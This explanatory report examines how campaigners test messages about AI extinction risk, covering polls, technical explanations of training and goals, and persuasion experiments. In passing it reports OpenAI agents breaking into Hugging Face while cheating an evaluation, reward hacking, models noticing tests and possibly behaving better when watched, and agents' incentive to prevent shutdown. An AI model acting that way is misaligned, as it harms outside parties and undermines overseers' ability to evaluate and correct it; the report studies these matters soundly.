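# Testing How to Explain Existential Risk from AI to the Public and Policymakers

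## What message testing is and who tests explanations of AI risk

Message testing means showing different versions of an explanation or appeal to samples of an audience and measuring which version works. Political campaigns and advertisers have relied on it for decades. In the 2020s it spread to groups that warn about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control of the future away from people. These groups test texts, videos and talking points on survey panels, on advertising platforms and in meetings with legislators, then revise them based on the results.

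People who explain AI risk test their messages because their own reactions are a poor guide to how others will respond. The argument is technical, most listeners have little background, and someone who has worked on it for years can no longer tell how it sounds to a newcomer. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed the warning and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Researchers routinely share such estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explained that a 10% estimate can be laboratory shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders heard it much as they would hear an aircraft maker announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Many took Hubinger's post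 for a blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

The AI Safety and Governance Fund, a small nonprofit, set out its argument that AI poses an existential risk in 2024 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. Programmers do not write a modern AI system line by line. A training process adjusts the system's weights, the trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody designs or fully understands the result. Developers know how to use more computing power to make AI systems better at achieving goals, but not how to control which goals a system pursues. If a system becomes more capable than people and does not care about them, it will achieve its goals even when that prevents people from achieving theirs. The Fund concludes that nobody should build superhuman systems with misaligned goals, meaning goals their developers did not intend. People dispute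 this conclusion and the odds of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has estimated the odds at 10% to 20%, while President Trump has called the warnings a hoax.

### A test in miniature

Suppose a campaign group has two candidate paragraphs. Paragraph A opens with the point that developers cannot choose an AI system's goals, and paragraph B with the point that prominent scientists rank the danger alongside nuclear war. Each paragraph is a message, meaning one specific text for one audience. The two differ in their frame, the aspect of the issue that comes first. The group recruits 1,000 adults and randomly assigns each of them to read A or B, so about 500 read each. Everyone then answers whether advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. Their answers are the outcome, which is what the test measures. Suppose 34% of those who read A answer "likely",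 compared with 28% of those who read B.

Because a coin toss decided who read which paragraph, the two groups should be similar in age, politics and prior worry about AI, apart from chance differences. A gap too large to be due to chance must come from the paragraphs. The 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66/500 + 0.28 × 0.72/500), or about 5.7 percentage points, so A's true advantage over B could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 12 points. If people had picked their own paragraph, the formula would not help, because those already worried about AI might have chosen A.

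Even if A clearly wins, the group won't know whether either paragraph changed anyone's mind. To find out, it needs a control group, a third random set of people who read something unrelated and answer the same question. If 33% of them also say "likely", A had almost no effect and B may have made readers less likely to give that answer. The paragraphs must also match in everything except the frame. If A is twice as long as B, or only A names a famous scientist, the group can't tell which difference caused the result.

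### Three aims, and who pursues them

Researchers could compare the same two paragraphs by readers' scores on a quiz about how AI systems acquire their goals, by how worried readers feel, or by how many readers sign a petition. These outcomes correspond to three separate aims: understanding the argument, worrying more, and mobilisation, the step from concern to political action. A message that achieves one aim may not achieve another. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. On the danger from AI itself, he mentioned the film *Terminator* and added that he could do nothing to control what happens. Making him more anxious would not change how he understands the problem or make him feel less helpless.

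The AI Safety and Governance Fund's priority is helping people understand the technical problem, and it counts concern as a success only when people are concerned "for valid reasons". AI Impacts, a research group best known for surveying AI researchers about the future of their field, studies which written arguments for the risk readers find persuasive.

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that uses media and survey data to raise AI as a public issue, says that it aims to mobilise people. Its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) studied more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe and identified five groups close to taking civic action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by authors from Seismic, the communications agency Blue State and the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, explains the reasoning. It argues that politicians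 respond to public demand chiefly on issues that voters rank as important, and that elites and institutions decide other issues, which the authors expect to favour the technology industry. They are therefore interested in public pressure, and when they report that extinction is a weak theme, they mean that it is weak at getting people to act. Social Change Lab, a British research group, also measures willingness to act, and gives its participants a real petition to sign.

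ControlAI, a campaign group, explains AI risk directly to legislators and asks them to support safety measures publicly. More than a hundred British parliamentarians have done so. Signing a statement is a form of action, but a politician can sign without having followed every step of the argument. Engagious, an American research firm, runs focus groups for clients, who decide how to use the results. It specialises in dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show their approval, so that researchers can see which sentences raise or lower it.

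### An early plan for the work

The Fund's 2024 project page on Manifund sets out an early programme for testing messages about AI risk. The first step was to find out which features of an explanation get the technical problem across, and to whom. The Fund expected "very different messages" to work for very different people, so it planned to vary its texts by audience from the start. It would test many versions with short feedback loops, share the results with other organisations, and only then spend heavily on the versions that worked. It also promised to watch for backlash and polarisation, and to avoid astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

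The Fund chose online advertising aimed at narrow audiences, and planned to compare how often people engaged with each message and what they did on the website afterwards. Mikhail Samin, who runs the Fund, argued that this would be much cheaper and faster than focus groups or paid survey participants. He conceded that advertising platforms do not show advertisements to random samples, so the test would only loosely be a randomized comparison, and that surveys of people who click would be skewed because those people selected themselves. The Fund's stated aim was for readers to understand the argument, but clicks, which it reported cost around ten cents each, are evidence of interest and not much evidence of understanding. The Fund acknowledged that it did not know how far people changed their minds in the long run and said it would need a larger budget to find out. At that point it had raised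 about $23,000, less than half of what it considered the minimum.

### What the public already thinks

Any message test starts from what its audience already believes, and by late 2026 Americans were uneasy about AI. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with only half of Republicans. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Roughly as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half said so about promoting innovation.

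A poll's wording can tilt such answers, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked the question in different ways. All five recruited respondents at random, unlike polls open to any volunteer. The wording did affect the results. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle option, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

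Answers about extinction vary much more with the question asked. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reads the combined 73% as most Americans believing that the risk exists, though a person can be somewhat concerned about a potential threat and still think it remote. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). A message test that measures "concern" will start from a much higher baseline than one that measures belief in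 a "high risk", leaving less room to record an effect.

Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In a September survey of 2,051 adults, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most worried AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried about human misuse. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it altogether. Support for regulation is still broad, so a campaign to persuade Americans that AI needs rules would mostly tell them what they already think. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development.

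The trend in fear of losing control of AI is harder to establish, and two accounts of it conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern as steady at around 60%, citing among others a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's survey from June 2025. A later forum post credits Seismic with finding that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. That figure looks unreliable. Seismic ran its survey only once, so it could not measure a two-year fall without using earlier numbers from another source. The key findings in the Seismic Foundation's announcement do not include such a drop, and four months after that announcement Seismic's staff wrote that concern was steady. "Steady" is also a loose description, because it is based on different surveys of different populations.

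The best series that repeats the same question in one country measures general unease about AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The series shows no sign of a collapse in concern, but it doesn't show what people think about loss of control in particular.

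### High concern, low priority

The concerns people express when a pollster asks about AI differ from those they would raise themselves. AI has scored low on salience, the importance people give an issue compared with other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a national poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. In it, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. By subtraction, about 2% of voters did both, which is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Those voters were therefore hardly more likely to prioritize AI than voters in general.

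Trippenbach and colleagues see the same gap after the best-known message in the field. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The researchers judge it the most successful effort of its kind at winning public and media attention, yet Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low afterwards. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile and only a limited measure of how much an issue is on people's minds. Their data also end a year before Coxon's resignation post reached its enormous audience.

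AI's low salience may also depend on where and when people were polled. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of 15 countries, including the United States, in which AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry as a source of anxiety. Voters can be anxious about AI without ranking it among their top two issues, so the two polls can both be accurate. Both also predate the September alarm. Later polls measured how worried Americans were, so it is unclear whether AI has since become a higher priority for them.

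## The technical ideas an explanation has to get across

A voter can tell a pollster that AI is likely to cause human extinction without knowing how that would happen. The explanation campaigners want people to understand rests on four claims. The first three are the steps of the AI Safety and Governance Fund's argument: nobody writes a model's weights, developers control its goals less reliably than its capabilities, and a far more capable system with different goals tends to prevail. The fourth is that companies are building agents that carry out long tasks on their own, as well as tools that respond to questions.

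Campaigners use a short, plain version of each claim in advertisements and meetings. Their published results are for whole advertisements and meetings, so they don't show how well any single phrase works.

### Weights that nobody wrote

People write the instructions in an ordinary program. If payroll software underpays someone, an engineer can look for the faulty line and correct it. An AI model also runs on code that people wrote, but most of that code just multiplies and adds numbers. The model's answers depend on numbers called weights, which are set during training through a long series of small corrections.

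A model with a single weight is enough to show one correction. This model multiplies its input by its weight. The weight starts at 1 and the input is 2, so the output is 2. The right answer for this example, the target, is 6. Training measures the mistake as the squared error, (output − target)², which is (2 − 6)² = 16. It then works out the gradient, the rate at which the squared error changes as the weight changes:

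gradient = 2 × (output − target) × input = 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16

The minus sign means that a slightly larger weight would give a smaller error. Training therefore moves the weight against the gradient, by a fraction known as the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05:

new weight = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The output is now 3.6, and the squared error has fallen from 16 to 5.76. The next correction raises the weight to 2.28, and each one after that closes 40% of the remaining distance to 3, the weight that gives an output of exactly 6. Nobody typed in 1.8, but people chose the example, the error formula and the learning rate, and those choices determined where the weight would end up.

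A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can have trillions of weights. In the first phase of training, the input is a stretch of text and the target is whatever came next in it. The training program calculates a gradient for the weights, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this with new stretches until it has processed trillions of words. In later phases, it scores the model's answers or its success at tasks, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anyone can see why 3 is the right weight in the small model, but a single weight in a large model means nothing by itself. An engineer who wants the model to stop flattering its users therefore has no faulty line of code to fix.

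The usual short version is "AI is grown, not built." In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, recommends it as a line that politicians can remember and repeat. García Martínez took the phrase from *The Compendium*, a 2024 text by Connor Leahy and others. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates the idea by contrasting a plant, which grows, with a bridge, which engineers construct. On Manifund, the AI Safety and Governance Fund proposes a more literal contrast between programs, which are instructions that humans made, and AI systems, which are trillions of numbers that computers found.

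The contrast with ordinary programs addresses a common misconception. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% chose the accurate answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers had written down rules for how to write, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

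A second misconception is more common, and the slogan does little to correct it. When the survey asked what a chatbot does as it responds, 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, and only 28% said that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Someone who pictures a database can agree that the chatbot was "grown" and still find it absurd that it might pursue a goal. Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to help, since 27% of regular users gave the accurate answer. Campaigners also can't rely on what people say they know. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that adults under 55 were more likely to claim a working or advanced knowledge of AI, but it didn't test what they knew.

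### How much anyone understands

Speakers often go from "grown, not built" straight to "nobody understands how it works". The second claim was a fair summary for years, but it is now too broad. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers first hoped to find one artificial neuron for each concept, but they didn't find this. In 2023 they had some success in matching concepts to combinations of neurons. By 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on simplified models were failing on real ones, and teams that mapped the same model got different maps.

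Two leading teams have since given up full understanding as their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the hurry is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems.

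Methods that partly read a model's internal states have become useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and a second copy to rebuild the state from that description. Rebuilding fails if the description leaves out too much, so training favors more informative descriptions. Anthropic used the method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention it. The training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other means.

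Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, made a bolder claim in October 2026. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. His preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is around 90%. The blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warned against comparing 1.7% directly with 90%. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that a readable neuron can still be part of something unreadable. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects might, in combination with others, be part of a plan for taking over the world. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda also thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is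 too loose, and Cammarata himself calls his essay a working hypothesis.

In late 2026, a speaker could defensibly say that researchers can read parts of what happens inside a model but can't fully explain its behaviour or guarantee what it will do in a new situation. ControlAI's briefings used a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that "maybe" 3% of the workings were understood. That was a loose guess when he made it, and if a speaker repeats it now, a well-informed listener may dispute the number and ignore the argument.

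Even when stated carefully, the claim that AI systems are black boxes doesn't establish much danger by itself. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents the argument that this ignorance could lead to catastrophe, along with two replies. People have long used and improved biological products without understanding their mechanisms, and a technology that is more likely to go wrong won't necessarily do so on a scale that threatens humanity. The "black boxes" argument also did poorly when AI Impacts tested it on readers. Its main use is to prepare people for the next claim, which would make no sense to someone who thinks engineers can open the program and edit the AI's aims.

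### Capability is easier to train than the right goal

In this argument, a goal is a result that a system's behaviour steers towards in many different situations, whether or not the system wants anything in the way a person does. The claim is that developers can dependably make systems better at reaching results, but their methods for choosing those results, or for checking which ones a system has learned to seek, are much less dependable.

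The standard small illustration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play well on levels where the coin was always at the far right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. They had rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but during training, going to the right-hand end earned exactly the same scores, so nobody could have told from the scores which of the two it had learned to do.

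In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working out how to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) treats this as a stark example of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by means its developers did not intend.

OpenAI has documented a sillier example in more detail. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). OpenAI traced the habit to a "nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward meant to teach this style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers without them. Later training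 spread the habit to other parts of the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI then dropped the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI also had to give its coding tool a written instruction not to talk about goblins.

A fondness for goblins is a habit of style, not a goal, but it is a useful case for testing the slogans. In its draft wording on Manifund, the Fund says developers "don't know how to influence" a system's goals. Taken literally, that is wrong, because training influences behaviour a great deal. Training produced the goblin habit, and OpenAI could find the cause and remove it. But the company could not control the effects of training precisely. It rewarded one thing, taught the model another, and learned of the difference from the model's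 output over several releases. It could do so because the word "goblin" is easy for anyone to see in an answer.

Verification is harder when the fault is less visible. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that no company can test a model in every situation it might meet, so developers rely on tests that stand in for the rest. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. But OpenAI found in one study that models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still informative, and calling safety tests worthless would be another overstatement.

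Better wording would be that developers can shape what a system does, but have no reliable way to give it exactly the goals they intend, or to confirm that they have. Anthropic's conduct supports this. In November 2026 it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to strengthen alignment, the match between a system's goals and its developers' intentions. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It would have no reason to do this if it already had a finished method, or if it had no influence over its models.

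Many listeners have seen a chatbot refuse a request, which seems to refute the claim. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, one respondent reasoned that companies can clearly control exactly what AI does, since most of them filter out illegal or sexual content. Refusals do show that companies influence what AI does, but CoinRun is a useful reply because its agent also did excellently in training, and its fault appeared only after researchers moved the coin.

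### The more capable side tends to get its way

On Manifund, the Fund compares people facing a superhuman AI system to monkeys facing humans. When the two want different things and the humans don't much care about the monkeys, the humans usually get what they want. AI Impacts gives a longer version of the argument, in which people will build systems that pursue goals autonomously but won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. Developers will train or select these systems to be highly competent, which will give the systems the power to achieve their goals. The argument concludes that AI systems will come to control the future and direct it in ways that are bad for people.

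The monkey comparison is easy to remember but open to objections. AI Impacts lists several against a similar argument, that AI would be like a second dominant species. Humans may dominate less because of individual intelligence than because culture lets them store and share knowledge. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. The longer argument is also open to doubt, because competence is one of several forms of power, and corporations are more competent than individuals but have not destroyed humanity.

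These objections weaken the claim that the smarter side always wins, which is what listeners may well remember from the analogy. They do less damage to the conditional claim that people should expect to lose if a system is far better than they are at things that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and research, if its goals conflict with theirs, and if they can't correct it. Sceptics can still deny any of these conditions, and most serious disagreement is about whether all of them will hold at once.

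AI Impacts also describes a route to the same outcome that involves no conflict. AI systems become better than people at making decisions, people hand over more and more decisions because the results are good, and eventually nobody can take them back. The main counterargument is that people already use software far superior to themselves at many tasks without losing control of it. This version has an advantage with audiences who picture a robot revolt, because it doesn't depend on one.

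Many people take the third claim to mean that AI will come to hate them. García Martínez lists this among the misconceptions that can derail a briefing, because people assume that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. The suggested correction is to explain that a system can correctly infer that its developer's intended strategy does not best serve its long-term goals. A chess program shows that planning against an opponent requires no malice. The monkey comparison makes a similar point, since humans clear forests without hating the animals in them. However, it may not correct the assumption that AI must be conscious, because the humans in the story are conscious and have desires. Describing AI in human-like language carries the same risk.

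### Agents as well as tools

Someone who uses AI as a tool asks for something, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. An agent receives an objective, breaks it into steps, takes actions such as running programs or sending messages, and checks the results, without anyone approving each step. The same model can be used either way, depending on the software around it and the permissions a company gives it. A misaligned goal does far more harm in a system that can act on it, because the agent may repeat a mistake many times before anyone looks, while a person reading a bad answer may catch the mistake before acting on it.

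In briefings that ended in May 2025, García Martínez told politicians that "it's not only tools that are being developed, but also agents". That now understates the point, since companies already use agents widely. OpenAI tests whether its agents get round explicit refusals, attack computer systems outside their task or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Such tests are meant to prevent events like the Hugging Face break-in. The word "autonomous" can also overstate how independent agents are, because people still assign most agents their tasks and set their permissions. The worry is about what an agent does while completing a task, or beyond it.

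Listeners tend to judge this claim by the chatbot they know. A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Others accept that an agent might misbehave but ask, as one of Rethink Priorities' respondents did, why nobody would switch it off. The usual answer has two parts, and people learn neither just from hearing that agents exist. First, an agent cannot complete its task after being shut down, so training for success can favour actions that prevent a shutdown. Second, the more work an organisation hands to its agents, the more it loses by stopping them, even when someone has noticed a problem.

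### Missing steps and other reasons for disbelief

The claims build on one another, so people who misunderstand an early one will have trouble with those that follow. Someone who believes that programmers write an AI system's rules will take the claim about goals to mean that the programmers were careless and should write better rules. The same person will assume that a hostile AI must have a hostile programmer. García Martínez quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that explainers usually go back one step towards what their audience already accepts, when they need to go back two or more. The practical advice is to explain how AI systems are created before mentioning that some of them scheme, and to replace terms such as "frontier systems" with a description of what they mean.

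The best evidence on how many people reject the risk because of such gaps comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In 2023, it asked 1,101 Americans about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, then coded the written reasons of the 342 who disagreed. A person could give several reasons.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
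| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it (not sentient, for example) | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

One respondent wrote that AI "will only do as programed", and another doubted that AI would have a reason to take over without emotions. The four claims are meant to correct these mistakes. At most 14.4% of the people who disagreed said that people will keep control, that AI isn't capable or that it lacks a body, so correcting those beliefs would address the stated reasons of only that share. The true share could be higher, because many of those who said that AI would not cause extinction gave no explanation, and some of them may have been thinking of a machine that follows its program.

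The most common objection was that other problems matter more, which has little to do with how AI works. Many people disliked the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and others put climate change first. Younger respondents were much more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% versus 27.8%). Some who objected to the comparison may still have favoured action on AI. Rethink Priorities also noticed that many people went directly from "AI can't do this now" to "nobody needs to worry now". An explanation aimed at them also has to cover how long it takes to prepare. One person pointed out that Siri couldn't even take down a text message reliably. Such remarks date from 2023, and the objection has probably become less persuasive since.

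Rethink Priorities recruited the study's respondents through an online panel and did not weight them to match the population. It cautioned that people may not know their real reasons for disagreeing, or may have so many that they would still disagree after someone answered the one they wrote down. It left future experiments to test whether correcting a misconception changes anyone's view.

### Ideas that are risky to spread alone

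An explanation can also fail because the audience takes in only part of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who has written at length about AI risk, described in 2023 how this might happen. You want to persuade a friend that AI could be enormously powerful within your lifetimes, and that building it in haste could be disastrous. You begin with the first point because it is easier to grasp and the second makes no sense without it. Your friend accepts the first point but never quite absorbs the second, and then tries to make sure that the right country or company builds powerful AI before anyone else does.

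Karnofsky therefore had doubts about spreading two kinds of message in isolation. The first stresses how important or near powerful AI is. The second stresses that AI is dangerous without saying how, or focuses on the risks that are easiest to understand. He was especially worried about governments and their national security staff, who are more used to thinking about rival countries than about dangers that threaten every country at once. He said he had seen the pattern in several significant cases but declined to name them, so his warning rests on his judgement and the plausibility of the mechanism.

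Of the four claims, the one about agents is the easiest to misuse in this way. A minister who learns only that companies are building systems that can do months of skilled work unsupervised has a reason to want their own country to get them first. The claim about goals changes that conclusion, because a system with misaligned goals endangers whoever builds it. Karnofsky listed the idea of a conflict between misaligned AI and all humans among several messages he thought important and helpful. He especially hoped people would explain the mechanism by which such goals could arise, because he feared the concern would otherwise sound like lazy anthropomorphism.

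Vague alarm creates a second problem later, because people who think the danger consists of visible misbehaviour will relax when the misbehaviour stops. Karnofsky feared that training might remove the embarrassing incidents by teaching systems to behave well only where someone would notice bad behaviour, though he wrote that the systems of the time did not really do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found unspoken awareness of tests in Claude Opus 4.6. This is not deception, but a system would need something like it to behave differently under observation. Telling the goblin story to a general audience could also lead people to relax, because it ends with OpenAI finding and fixing the fault.

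By Karnofsky's demanding standard, listeners should be able to hold a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth. Few message tests measure comprehension at all, and most measure agreement, worry, clicks or signatures. According to Shapira, in *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, two Hollywood producers made a clip about ChatGPT's goblins that reached a million views, but a view count doesn't measure whether anyone learned how a reward goes wrong. The Searchlight survey included factual questions, though its respondents had not just read an explanation. A campaign group could give people a message and then ask them about a case it did not mention. For example, it could ask whether engineers who discover that their company's model lies to customers can solve the problem by deleting the line of code responsible. Someone who has memorised "grown, not built" without understanding it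 may well wrongly answer yes.

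## Measuring whether an explanation changed anyone's mind

Comprehension questions are one of several ways to measure a message's effect. The table ranks the common measures, starting with those on which a message can most easily score well without changing anyone's mind.

| Outcome | What a good result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the message as compelling | Readers approved of the text | They may approve and believe exactly what they did before |
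| Saying one is now more concerned | Readers are concerned | Many of them were concerned already |
| A changed probability of extinction | Stated belief moved | Numbers wobble, and the answer format shifts them |
| Correct answers about the argument | Readers understood it | They may understand it and reject it |
| Support for a policy | Readers would back government action | Agreeing costs nothing, and support is often high to begin with |
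| An action, such as signing a petition | Readers will spend some effort | They may act without following the argument |
| Any of these, weeks later | The effect lasted | People drop out before the follow-up |

A group still has to choose an outcome that fits its aim and has room to rise. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, for example, 86% already favoured independent safety standards, so no message could raise support by more than 14 points.

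Testers often measure an easy outcome in place of a hard one, hoping the same message would do best on both. Ratings of persuasiveness are a poor substitute. Across 151 pairs of messages in persuasion research, the message that people rated as more persuasive was the more effective one in only 58% of cases, which is not significantly better than chance. Measured attitudes are a better substitute. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results within 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A group that wants petition signatures could therefore learn a lot from asking people whether they intend to sign, but less from asking how likely they think extinction is, because that belief is not about the petition.

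### The AI Impacts polls

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (September 2024) describes an attempt to compare arguments by their effect on belief. AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. It calls the work small and scrappy, and the puzzling results illustrate what can go wrong.

Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantially disempower people. They then read one of eleven short texts, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the texts argued for the risk. The eleventh, a control, argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, but had the same introduction as the others, which presented it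 as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity.

In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points for the real arguments. With 500 participants, about 100 moved up and 75 moved down. If the texts had no effect and each of these 175 people was equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The main round is therefore weak evidence that the arguments raised anyone's estimate.

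The results depended heavily on how people entered their answers. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice without remembering the number. Button users changed their answers about as often as those who typed. This surprised AI Impacts, because leaving a wide range takes a bigger change of mind. Button users also gave substantially lower estimates before reading any arguments. Nathan Young, who ran the polls with a colleague, suspects that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

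Answer formats can distort such estimates far more than this. In a survey related to the work that the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. When researchers later asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could be responsible. Many people evidently have no settled number in mind, so a move from 11% to 13% after reading an argument means little unless a comparison group answered in the same format.

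At first, AI Impacts had also listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who read these versions, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it, even though many said they found the argument fairly compelling. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The reversal is striking, although the comparison was not randomised because people saw the two versions in different rounds. One reader of the post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, to find out whether people were weighing the objections or just reacting to the fact that there were some. The result also casts doubt on whether gains from one-sided texts last. Readers will later hear objections, and a test that ends when they finish reading cannot measure how much of the gain remains.

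All eleven texts had average compellingness ratings between 2 and 3 out of 5. The text about AI's effect on music ranked third highest on that rating but third lowest at raising participants' estimates of the risk. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a real argument from noise. A kinder explanation is that the text made a good case that AI will affect music, and the question did not specify what the text should be compelling evidence for. Either way, the rating was useless for its purpose. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

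The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes going out of control. These were the arguments that people with much more power might choose futures that others would find catastrophic, that AI would speed up and spread other dangerous technologies, and that events would move too fast for people to make real choices. Arguments about AI systems as competitors, including the "second species" argument, came next. The black-boxes argument ranked near the bottom, along with the arguments from AI's large impacts and from competition.

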